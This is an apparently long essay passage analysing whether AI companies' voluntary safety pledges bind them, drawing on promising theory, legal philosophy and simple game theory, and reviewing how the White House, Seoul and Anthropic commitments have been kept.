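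Someone who only states an intention also has duties. According to Owens, she must be sincere, have reasonable grounds to think she will act as she says, and take reasonable steps to warn people if she changes her mind. So even if A's pledge was only a statement of its present policy, A should have warned B and C before releasing its model. If it didn't, it may have to compensate them for what they lost by relying on the statement. That could be much less than they would have gained had A held its model back.

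People often leave it unclear whether they are making a promise. In an example from the legal theorist Charles Fried, a man sells a house and tells the buyer that he intends to build his own home on the empty lot next door. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a petrol station on it. Scanlon thinks that if the conditions of Principle F hold, it is reasonable to require a speaker who does not want to be bound to say so at the time. Owens thinks it rather unfair to hold the seller to a plan he never meant to commit to, just because he forgot to warn the buyer.

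Patrick Atiyah, another legal theorist, went further than Scanlon. He argued that a promise is valid whenever others can reasonably take someone's behavior as a sign that he intends to bind himself. Owens replies with the case of a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the bride is standing in for the woman he loves. It would be absurd to say that he must now give up marrying the woman he loves.

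Atiyah's test is harder to reject when applied to a company's published pledge. The bridegroom made an innocent mistake, but a company can have several people check a document and can easily add a sentence of warning. Its intention may also be hard to establish, since the directors may have meant one thing and the staff who wrote the pledge another. If A wanted the credit for making a commitment, it cannot fairly say afterwards that it privately meant something weaker.

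A pledge can be vague and still bind. Owens accepts that someone can promise to do a thing while leaving it quite vague what would count as doing it. But other people can demand less under a vague promise. If A had promised only to develop AI responsibly, B and C could have accused it of bad faith in an extreme case, but would have found it hard to object to any particular release. The actual pledge sets a level of risk, but it would still be weak if A alone could decide how to measure that risk, because the others could then demand little more than an honest measurement.

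### Duress and release

Philosophers usually hold that agreements made under duress are not binding, and many say they are not agreements at all. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, disputes both claims. She compares two ways of getting Betty to sign a contract to buy a house. A trickster covers up the text so that Betty thinks she is giving him her autograph. A gunman shows her the contract and threatens to shoot. In the first case Betty never decides to sign a contract, so she has not agreed to anything. In the second she does decide to sign, because she has no acceptable alternative. We naturally say that the gunman forced her to agree, which implies that she did agree.

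Gilbert concludes that coerced agreements create real obligations, though the parties should not always fulfil them. Many people will think that a gunman who forces Betty to agree to a sale has no right to anything from her. Gilbert can soften her conclusion by distinguishing having the standing to make a demand from being justified in making it, so she need not say that the gunman may insist on the sale. But it still seems strange that he has any standing to reproach Betty for backing out.

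Suppose a government forced A to sign the pledge by threatening to shut A down. Even on the usual view of duress, A may still owe something to B and C, because they did not make the threat. A woman who borrows from a friend to pay a kidnapper has no real choice about borrowing, but she still owes her friend the money. B and C would have a weaker case if they had asked the government to make the threat, or had known about it when they accepted A's pledge.

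If company A owes it only to companies B and C to keep a pledge, B and C can release A, and all three can agree to abandon the pledge as soon as it becomes expensive. Hobbes observed that a man who is bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. Three companies bound only to one another are collectively in much the same position.

The companies could try to prevent this by promising never to release one another. Owens discusses a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise not to sell him cigarettes, even if he later tries to take back the request. Owens thinks most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist would wrong him by giving in. The smoker now wants the cigarettes, though he had earlier wanted protection from himself. The companies would face the same uncertainty if they all changed their minds.

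A promise made to the residents as well would be harder to abandon, because B and C could not waive the residents' claims. But it might be too hard to change, since if every resident had to consent, one person could keep an outdated safety test in force for ever. A company that makes a pledge to a large group of people therefore has reason to say who may agree to changes on their behalf.

### Escape clauses and rivals

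Owens argues that a promisor who keeps the right to change her mind and give a warning instead does not give the recipient authority over her conduct. A pledge that lets A revise its policy whenever it likes is therefore closer to a statement of intention, and A's main duty is to announce the change. If the pledge allows revision only after ninety days' notice, A has a firm obligation for those ninety days, during which B and C can reconsider their own plans.

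A promise without an escape clause can still give way to a serious enough reason. Rawls's rule of promising allows for excusing conditions, and Principle F allows for special justification. Ordinary inconvenience is not enough, in Raz's view, because a promise gives the promisor both a reason to act and a reason to disregard most of the considerations against acting. A might be justified in releasing its model if doctors urgently needed it to stop an epidemic, but not because it was losing customers, since it had agreed to bear that kind of cost.

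Hobbes proposed a useful limit on appeals to changed circumstances. He thought that where no common power could compel performance, a reasonable suspicion that the other side would not perform could void an agreement that neither side had yet carried out. But the suspicion had to arise from something new. If a fact did not stop someone from making a promise, it should not excuse him from keeping it. A knew when it signed that D had not signed and might compete freely, so by this rule D's competition does not excuse A from its pledge. If A wanted to be released when D competed, it should have written that condition into the pledge.

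Suppose the companies had done so, and each had promised to hold back dangerous models for as long as the other two did. If all three hold back, they all keep their promises. But if all three release their models at the same moment, nobody breaks a promise, because nobody's condition is met. This pledge protects each company from being the only one to hold back, but it does not require any of them to start. If B and C are already holding back when A releases its model, A breaks its promise, and the other two are free to release theirs.

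The companies could avoid the problem by making their commitments depend on one another's signatures instead. Gilbert's account works this way. Bob knows that he and Lily will not be jointly committed unless she also expresses her readiness, but once she does, their commitment is unconditional.

A clause that lets A release its model if D releases a similar one allows D to end A's obligation to B and C, even though D has promised nothing. The clause may be reasonable, since A's restraint might protect nobody once an equally dangerous model is available. Often, though, a second dangerous model will add to the danger. Even if B and C have agreed to the clause, it can cancel only what A owes them, and the residents may have a claim that does not come from the pledge.

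### Duties that exist without the pledge

If A broke a promise to B and C, it committed an injustice in the broad sense, though breaking the promise would not by itself be an injustice in Nagel's sense. Aristotle treated keeping agreements as a matter of justice. Hobbes, who disagreed with him about much else, called it injustice to undo what one has voluntarily done, even though he thought words were too weak to restrain people without the fear of punishment.

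A pledge may create a new duty or specify one that already exists. A restaurant that promises its customers a free dessert creates a duty, since it could otherwise have charged them. If it promises not to serve spoiled meat, it only acknowledges a duty it already had. A promise to keep its fridges below five degrees partly acknowledges a duty and partly creates one, because customers were already entitled to safe food but now have a definite standard to hold the restaurant to.

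The AI companies' pledge resembles the promise about the fridges. It is hard to say how much risk the residents' right not to be endangered rules out, because driving cars and building dams also endanger people who have not consented. By publishing a limit, A told the residents which models it considered too dangerous to release. When A released a model above the limit, it owed them an explanation of what had changed, even if it had never promised them anything.

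The residents' claim is stronger if they relied on the pledge. A hospital might have put off replacing its old software because it believed that no company would release a model capable of breaking into it. Some residents might have dropped a campaign for a safety law. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that someone who makes a promise invites others to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs those who lose something as a result. Even if A only stated an intention, it should have warned the hospital early enough for the hospital to protect itself.

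The limit in the pledge does not determine exactly what A owes the residents. Chicken from a fridge at six degrees may be safe, and a model slightly above a very cautious limit may put nobody in serious danger. By exceeding such a limit, A could wrong B and C without wronging the residents. If the companies had set the limit too high, A could keep its promise to B and C and still endanger the residents without good reason.

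A duty that the pledge only specifies does not depend on the conditions that make a promise binding. A owes the residents reasonable care even if a government forced it to sign, nobody accepted the pledge, B and C later released it, or it withdrew the pledge with proper notice. D has the same duty although it never signed. Owens points out that someone who already has an obligation does not get rid of it by saying "I can't promise to do it, though I shall try". D may reject the other companies' way of measuring risk, but it then needs its own defensible way to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

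## What does binding law have that a voluntary commitment lacks?

Suppose the residents' government copies the companies' pledge word for word into a statute. The limit on risk stays the same, but A can no longer withdraw from it, D must comply although it never signed, and a company that releases a dangerous model may end up in court. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) makes a similar point about agreements between governments. An explicitly non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute, so the difference between them must be something other than content.

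One obvious answer is punishment. The English jurist John Austin (1790–1859) held that laws are a sovereign's commands backed by threats, and that to have a legal duty is to risk some harm, however small, for disobeying. If he was right, a pledge that nobody can be punished for breaking creates nothing like a legal duty.

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) persuaded most philosophers that Austin was wrong to equate legal obligation with the threat of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) sets out several of Hart's objections. A country's highest court has a duty to apply the law even if nobody can punish it for failing to. "You must not murder" cannot just mean "if you murder, you will go to prison", because judges do not regard murdering and serving the sentence as an acceptable alternative. Hart also observed that a gunman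 can leave his victim little choice about handing over her money, but cannot give her an obligation to do so.

Hart thought that sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist. In his view, legal systems need coercion because people are selfish and fallible and resources are scarce, not because coercion is part of the concept of law (Woodbury-Smith 2020). The debate continues, and Frederick Schauer defended a new version of the sanction theory in 2015. But if Hart is right, the lack of a penalty does not by itself show that a pledge creates no duty.

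### Rules about rules

Hart thought Austin had overlooked secondary rules, which people use to manage other rules. Primary rules require people to do things or refrain from them, as tax law and criminal law do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes three kinds of secondary rule that a developed legal system adds. Officials use a rule of recognition to identify which rules belong to the system, for instance because parliament passed them. Rules of change allow people to add, amend and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication determine who decides whether someone has broken a rule.

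Suppose company A announces on its website that the pledge now allows riskier models if hospitals will use them. This could be an amendment, a breach or just A's opinion. If the limit on risk were in a statute, anyone could check whether the legislature had amended it. But if the companies agreed on nothing except the limit, they have no way to settle what A's announcement counts as. They also have no way to settle a dispute in which A says its model tested below the limit and company B says it tested above.

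Law and promising differ in degree, because promising also has simple secondary rules. People know roughly what counts as a promise, and the person who receives one can change what the promisor owes by waiving it. The main thing promising lacks is a rule of adjudication, so if two friends disagree about whether one of them kept her word, no one has the authority to settle it. Companies can fill this gap by agreeing, for example, that a named laboratory's test result is final.

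Hart held that a legal system exists if its officials accept the secondary rules as common standards and most people obey the primary rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the gunman problem unsolved, since a gunman's victim has no obligation to hand over money even if the gunman sincerely believes he is entitled to it. Hart can reply that he was explaining what makes a duty legally valid, and that people are morally bound by it only if they have good moral reasons to comply. So a statute does not automatically create an obligation of justice in the broad sense. If A had bribed legislators to pass a safety law that did nothing except ruin D, the law might be valid, but D would hardly wrong A by breaking it.

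### Whose judgement counts

Joseph Raz argued that law essentially involves a claim to authority. Lawmakers expect people to follow their directives instead of acting on their own view of the merits. A driver is supposed to obey the speed limit, not weigh it against being late for work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001), Raz thinks such a claim is legitimate if people are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following the directive than by judging for themselves. Drivers often misjudge what speed is safe, so most do better by keeping to the limit.

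AI companies may be in a similar position. Even an honest company that has spent a year building a model is badly placed to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. But on Raz's account, a regulator has legitimate authority over that decision only if its rules lead to better decisions than the companies would make alone. A regulator that knew very little about the models might not meet this test.

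For Raz, a promise, like a law, limits what the party bound by it may reconsider. A party that signs a pledge must follow its own earlier decision in place of its later judgement. A statute instead requires it to accept the lawmakers' decision, and requires the same of parties that have made no commitment.

Raz also thought that a directive can settle a question only if people can tell what it requires without answering that same question. A rule against releasing models that score above 40 on a given test meets this condition, but a rule against releasing "unacceptably dangerous" models does not, because each company still has to decide what is unacceptable.

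Some critics think Raz goes too far in asking people to set their own judgement aside. Someone driving an injured child to hospital on an empty road surely may consider breaking the speed limit. These critics say a directive creates only a presumption against acting on other reasons, and a special situation can rebut that presumption. Raz can accept much of this, since he thinks an obligation excludes only some competing reasons.

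### Who has to comply, and with what

A statute applies to everyone in its territory, including companies founded after it passes. A treaty generally binds only the governments that join it, and a pledge binds only the companies that make it. This limits what a pledge can do in an industry that new companies keep entering, because each newcomer can choose whether to sign.

A company can escape a statute by moving abroad, or lobby for its repeal, but it cannot simply declare itself exempt. Governments have more freedom under treaties. International law requires them to keep their agreements in good faith even if their preferences change, but many treaties contain escape clauses. Most arms control agreements let a government withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues contrast this with the European Convention on Human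 Rights, which allows governments to restrict some rights in an emergency but lets a court review whether the restrictions were justified. A pledge with an exit clause is much weaker if the company that wants to leave alone decides whether the clause applies.

Rules also need reasonably definite content. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, whose rules are secret, unclear, inconsistent, retroactive and always changing. Fuller thought that Rex fails to make law, because nobody can guide their conduct by such rules. Signatories to a pledge can easily avoid these faults by publishing a clear limit in advance and not changing it. But if a company raised its limit after every test to fit whatever it had just built, the limit would fail to guide its conduct, much like Rex's rules.

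A precise rule need not be demanding. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, but a limit of 55 will change nothing. Similarly, a pledge could state an exact level of risk that no company was likely to reach for years.

### Complaints, judges and penalties

A statute can give the injured person, a regulator or a public prosecutor the right to take a company to court. International law traditionally gave standing only to a state that the breach had injured, but this rule has loosened. In 2022, for instance, the International Court of Justice let The Gambia proceed with a genocide case against Myanmar, although the alleged victims were not Gambian. A government that wins a claim may be owed restitution, money or an apology. Under a non-binding declaration, governments can criticise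 one another and apply political pressure, but they cannot make legal claims. Similarly, a company that breaks an informal pledge generally faces criticism and pressure rather than legal claims, unless a court treats the pledge as a contract or a regulator treats it as misleading advertising.

An independent judge matters most when the rules are vague. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could mean many things. The courts gave it a more definite meaning case by case. Without such a court, the people a vague rule is meant to restrict usually interpret it themselves. An industry pledge therefore needs precise wording even more than a statute does.

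The penalties for breaking a law and breaking a pledge also differ. A court can fine a company that breaks the law, and a government may be allowed to withhold equivalent benefits from a partner that violates a treaty. A company that breaks a pledge may lose customers, staff or the trust of its rivals. Finally, as Nagel stresses, a state makes law in the name of the people who must obey it.

Individual instruments differ a good deal, but the typical cases compare as follows:

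| Feature | Statute | Treaty | Industry pledge | Political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for recognising, changing and adjudicating rules | Yes | Yes, though often no compulsory court | Only what the companies agree | Few |
| Claim to replace the subject's own judgement | Yes | Yes, for member states | Only if it amounts to a promise | Usually weak |
| Application to those who did not sign | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
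| No exit at will | Yes | Often exit after notice | Usually exit at will | Exit at will |
| Definite content | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often general |
| Someone with standing to complain | Yes, in court | Mainly injured states | Signatories, usually only morally | Governments, politically |
| Independent judge | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Sanctions | Usually | Sometimes | Mainly loss of trust or business | Mainly criticism |
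| Authorship in the name of those governed | Yes | Indirectly, through governments | No | Governments speak for citizens but do not rule them by it |

### Three scales, and the case for softer law

Abbott and colleagues reduce many of these differences to three scales. Obligation is how legally binding a commitment is. Precision is how clearly it defines the required conduct. Delegation is how far the parties let others interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. The WTO agreement on patents and other intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act, which Western and Soviet-bloc governments signed in 1975, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding, and it delegates little.

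Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of these scales, because otherwise nobody could use them to test whether harder law leads to better compliance. The scales also don't record in whose name the rules are made, so an agreement could reach the top of every scale without meeting Nagel's condition.

Softer arrangements are sometimes a better choice than hard law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that they are easier to agree on, leave governments more of their independence and let parties with different interests compromise. They also help when nobody yet knows which rules will work. If a government had written a particular safety test into a statute, and researchers then found that dangerous models could pass it, amending the law might take years.

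A soft agreement can also prepare the way for a harder one. Governments signed a binding but vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later they added precise rules in the Montreal Protocol. But a harder agreement may not follow. Companies might offer a pledge in order to delay a statute, and they would then have a reason to keep the pledge vague for as long as possible.

### Duties, claims, compliance and Nagel's condition

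Whether A has any duty under the pledge depends mainly on whether it gave up some freedom to decide. If A could withdraw freely, or if the wording were very loose, it would have little duty. But A can still owe it to B and C to do what it pledged, even without a court, regulator or fine to enforce the pledge. D has no duty under the pledge because it never signed.

Legal standing, an independent judge and definite terms affect whether people can press their claims more than whether they have them. A worker whose employer withholds her wages has a right to them even if her country has no labour court. But she can't get a ruling, and if her contract promises only "fair pay", she may not be able to show how much she is owed.

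Sanctions mainly affect whether people keep their commitments. Independent judges and rules for settling disputes also encourage compliance, since a company is more likely to keep a commitment if it expects others to find out when it doesn't.

Nagel's condition depends on different features, namely force, membership that people did not choose, and rules made in their name. Suppose A, B and C turn their pledge into an enforceable contract, with an exact test, an arbitrator and heavy fines. The pledge is now much more reliable, but it is still what Nagel calls a contract among independent parties, so it does not meet his condition for obligations of socioeconomic justice.

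### When does keeping a pledge pay?

A simple game can show when a pledge needs a penalty. Suppose that A and B each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep their pledge. They care only about their own payoffs, which are invented for illustration:

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
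| A breaks the pledge | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the pledge, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the pledge, A gets 1 by breaking it and nothing by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the pledge whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

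Suppose an inspector detects a breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. If B keeps the pledge, A gets 3 from keeping it and can expect 4 − *pF* from breaking it, so A does better by keeping it if *pF* > 1. If B breaks the pledge, A gets 0 from keeping it and can expect 1 − *pF* from breaking it, so the condition is again *pF* > 1. An inspector who detects half of all breaches therefore needs a penalty above 2. One who detects a twentieth of them needs a penalty above 20, which may be more than the company can pay. If it is, a larger fine would not help, and inspection would have to improve instead.

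Next, suppose that a company which breaks the pledge alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers avoid companies that break promises to their partners. The other payoffs stay the same. If A expects B to keep the pledge, A now does better by keeping it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. But if A expects B to break it, A still does better by breaking it. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will keep the pledge. Keeping it gives A an expected payoff of 3*q*, and breaking it gives 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*), so keeping it is better if *q* is greater than two-thirds. A pledge that makes each company that confident in the other can therefore be enough to get both to keep it without any penalty.

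The pledge has to be credible, however, and B's word alone may not make it so. Even if B intends to break the pledge, it wants A to comply, because B then gets 2.5 instead of 1. So B has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. A will need another reason to trust the pledge, such as B's record or evidence that B has cancelled the launch.

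Company D, which did not join the pledge, can also weaken it by taking customers from the companies that hold back. Mutual restraint might then be worth only 2 to each of them, and A would do better by breaking the pledge alone and getting 2.5. A pledge that would have worked if every company in the industry had joined can therefore fail because one stayed out.

Repetition can help sustain the pledge even with the original payoffs. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each keeps the pledge until the other breaks it, then breaks it every year after that. If A breaks the pledge, it gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year. A does better by keeping the pledge as long as it values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. But B punishes A by releasing dangerous models of its own, which harms the residents, whereas a fine would punish A without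 endangering anyone else.

Penalties can also backfire. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from studies of contracts that coercive sanctions can crowd out people's own reasons for keeping agreements. Suppose A would make a profit of 4 by breaking the pledge while B keeps it, but would count betraying B as a loss of 1.5. A keeps the pledge, since the remaining 2.5 is less than the 3 it gets by keeping it. Then a regulator introduces a fine with an expected cost of 0.5, and A's directors start to see the fine as the price of a release. They no longer feel that they are betraying anyone, so breaking the pledge is now worth 3.5, and A breaks it. A small fine can therefore be worse than none, though an expected fine above 1 would still deter A.

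### Does justice need a sovereign?

Hobbes thought justice was possible only under a sovereign. As Walton reports the argument, rules of justice serve everyone's interests if people generally follow them, but nobody can count on this unless some power makes the others comply. Nagel extends the point to unselfish people. B might want to protect the residents and still see little use in withholding a model if A is about to release an equally dangerous one.

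The prisoner's dilemma supports Hobbes up to a point. If two companies meet only once and each gains by breaking its word, something has to make breaking it less attractive. An arbitrator who could make them forfeit a deposit might be enough, without a ruler who has power over every part of their lives. In an assurance game, the companies need only enough confidence in each other. If they meet repeatedly, they may be able to enforce the pledge themselves.

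Walton is unsure whether justice needs enforcement. He points out that people in Britain have long given blood without being forced to. But a donor loses little, and her blood helps a patient even if nobody else donates, whereas a company that holds back alone may lose its business and protect nobody. The companies' situation is closer to Walton's example in favour of enforcement, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He thinks the treaty's failures illustrate how a few defectors can undo cooperation.

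Walton's main reply to Hobbes works even if justice needs enforcement. A sceptic who thinks that it does, and that the world lacks an enforcer, might conclude that global justice is an illusion. Walton answers that we could just as well conclude that we should give international institutions the power to enforce it. He is right that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, but his own doesn't follow either without the further premises that people can create such a power and have a duty to do so.

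Hobbes's argument fits better with the view that enforcement helps secure justice than with the view that justice cannot exist without it. The argument explains why people who would all gain from restraint need assurance before they can safely practise it. Hobbes held that the laws of nature always oblige people to want them to take effect, but do not oblige anyone to make himself easy prey by following them alone. On this view, a lack of assurance can excuse company B from holding back while company A does as it likes, but not from trying to make mutual restraint possible. If A offers to let an independent inspector examine both companies' models, and B refuses without a good reason, B can no longer use its distrust of A as an excuse.

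## What have AI companies' safety pledges bound them to, and have they been kept?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have made several pledges like the one by companies A, B and C. If such a pledge is a promise, a company that breaks it commits an injustice in the broad sense, though on Nagel's view none of the pledges creates duties of socioeconomic justice. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, because the pledges are loosely worded and outsiders see little of what the company does.

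### What the companies undertook to do

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies pledged to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model.

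*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes much of the commitments' wording, which varies in strength. The companies "commit to" red-teaming, but only to "work toward" sharing information about risks. A company could do that for years, share nothing, and still claim to have kept its word. The companies also "commit generally" to protecting children, without specifying which harms they mean.

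It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model released since. If it means the date of each release, they never apply to a company that stays slightly behind the leader. The September version avoided this problem by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

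The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. That gave them no right to withdraw at will, although it was weaker than a promise to keep the commitments until then. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to twenty. The Seoul text is stronger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This is close to what A, B and C pledged, except that they agreed on a single limit, while each Seoul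 signatory chooses its own and judges for itself whether a model exceeds it.

The Seoul signatories also pledged to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. Each company decides when the exception applies, but it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

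Anthropic has also had its own safety policy since 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House. The main terms of all these pledges are as follows:

| Pledge | Strongest wording | Conditions and exit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | "Commit to" testing, but only "work toward" sharing information | Meant to last until regulation replaces them | None |
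| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Not to develop or deploy" a model that is too risky | Each company sets its own thresholds | Whatever the company publishes or shares with governments |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic's board may amend it | Limited |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Publish reports on risk | No general pledge to pause | Reviews by METR and others |
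| Evaluator pledges (September 2026) | Give outsiders access inside the company | Each company negotiates the access | Evaluators the company chooses |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company "should" adopt four layers of controls | No stated end or penalty | An auditor the company chooses |

None of these pledges appoints a judge to settle disputes or sets a penalty for a breach. The signatories also differ from one pledge to the next. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges but not the September 2026 accord.

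### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. One indicator, for example, was whether the company offers rewards to people who report flaws. For every company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave one point for sufficient evidence and none otherwise, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

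The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed a year after the first group. The averages also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
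| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Wang and colleagues also give a lower figure of 17 per cent for the security of model weights. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in one part of their paper and full marks in another.

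A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything about how they were keeping them, so a company with excellent security could score zero by disclosing nothing about it. It might have a good reason for this, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. The score for public reporting is more informative, because a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken that promise.

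Some high scores also mean less than they seem to. Companies that did not make audio or image models received full credit for marking such content, because they had none to mark. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company did other things that undermined them. Meta earned its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

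The two researchers used the same rubric to score whether companies had shown that they did what they said, and initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores. That is reasonable for a study of this kind, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail the companies published. If careful readers can't agree on what a commitment requires, a company can easily interpret it in its own favour.

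The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but none had supported projects to help citizens understand the technology, which would have benefited the company less. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The first seven signatories also did better than those who joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to what they pledged. If so, some of them kept their commitments largely by carrying on as before, which gave the public little additional protection.

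Independent reporting gives the findings some support. A year after the first companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and reporting by outsiders. So it seems that the companies kept some of the commitments, but that by the end of 2024 none had publicly shown that it had kept them all.

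### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

One of the Seoul commitments is much easier to check. The signatories pledged that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they would identify and handle severe risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025.

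Longterm Wiki (2025) names the twelve, reproducing a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

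These eight companies appear to have broken a promise. They knew what they had to publish and when, and they did not need their rivals' cooperation to do it. The other signatories can complain that the eight did not do what they had all openly agreed to do, and that the eight shared in the good publicity from the summit without doing their part. Governments that welcomed the commitments, and people who were reassured by them, may also have a complaint.

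The twelve have kept the promise to publish, but this does not show that they have kept the more important promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. A framework may set very high thresholds, and outsiders rarely know when a company has held a model back. In one public case, reported in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The Seoul text requires this kind of restraint, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it, including fear of lawsuits.

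In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, made a similar domestic pledge to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. As with the White House commitments, the missing results may mean that the companies didn't do the evaluations or only that they didn't publish them.

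### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind, in September 2023 after developing it with METR. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, described such policies as sets of "if-then commitments", under which a company must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy required it to pause development if its protections were inadequate.

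Anthropic acted on the policy in May 2025. It could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold, so it launched the model with stronger protections. But in February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, a news site, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, like the one companies A and B face. If Anthropic stopped work while its rivals continued, it would fall behind, and the public might be no safer because the rivals would release their models anyway.

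Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what its policy allowed. Earlier versions let the board amend the policy after consulting a trust that elects some of the company's directors, and required Anthropic to publish any change before it took effect. By Owens's reasoning about escape clauses, Anthropic did not break its word merely by changing the policy, but it would have if it had continued to develop a model without adequate protections while the old policy was in force.

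But a power to amend may have limits. A landlord who reserves the right to update the house rules cannot use it to stop heating the building. The commitment to pause was arguably as central to Anthropic's policy as heating is to a tenancy, because without it the policy set no fixed consequence if the protections were not ready. If Anthropic knew that people regarded the pause as a lasting limit, and encouraged them to, a clause allowing the board to remove it is a weak defence.

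Anthropic did not address the policy to anyone in particular, so it is also unclear who could complain. A researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a fairly strong case, at least on Scanlon's view that people ought not to manipulate one another's expectations. Lawmakers who put off a bill because they trusted the policy might have a case too. Rival companies have a weak case because they offered no restraint in return. Someone who never heard of the policy cannot complain that Anthropic misled her, but she still has a right not to be endangered, regardless of the policy.

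Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which its own board cannot amend, so it is still committed not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments allow signatories to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. This gives a company some freedom over how it manages risk, but it hardly permits the company to go ahead with a model whose risks it considers intolerable. Anthropic could reply that it has changed its view of which risks are intolerable, given what its rivals are doing. If the text allows that reply, the strongest sentence in the Seoul commitments requires very little.

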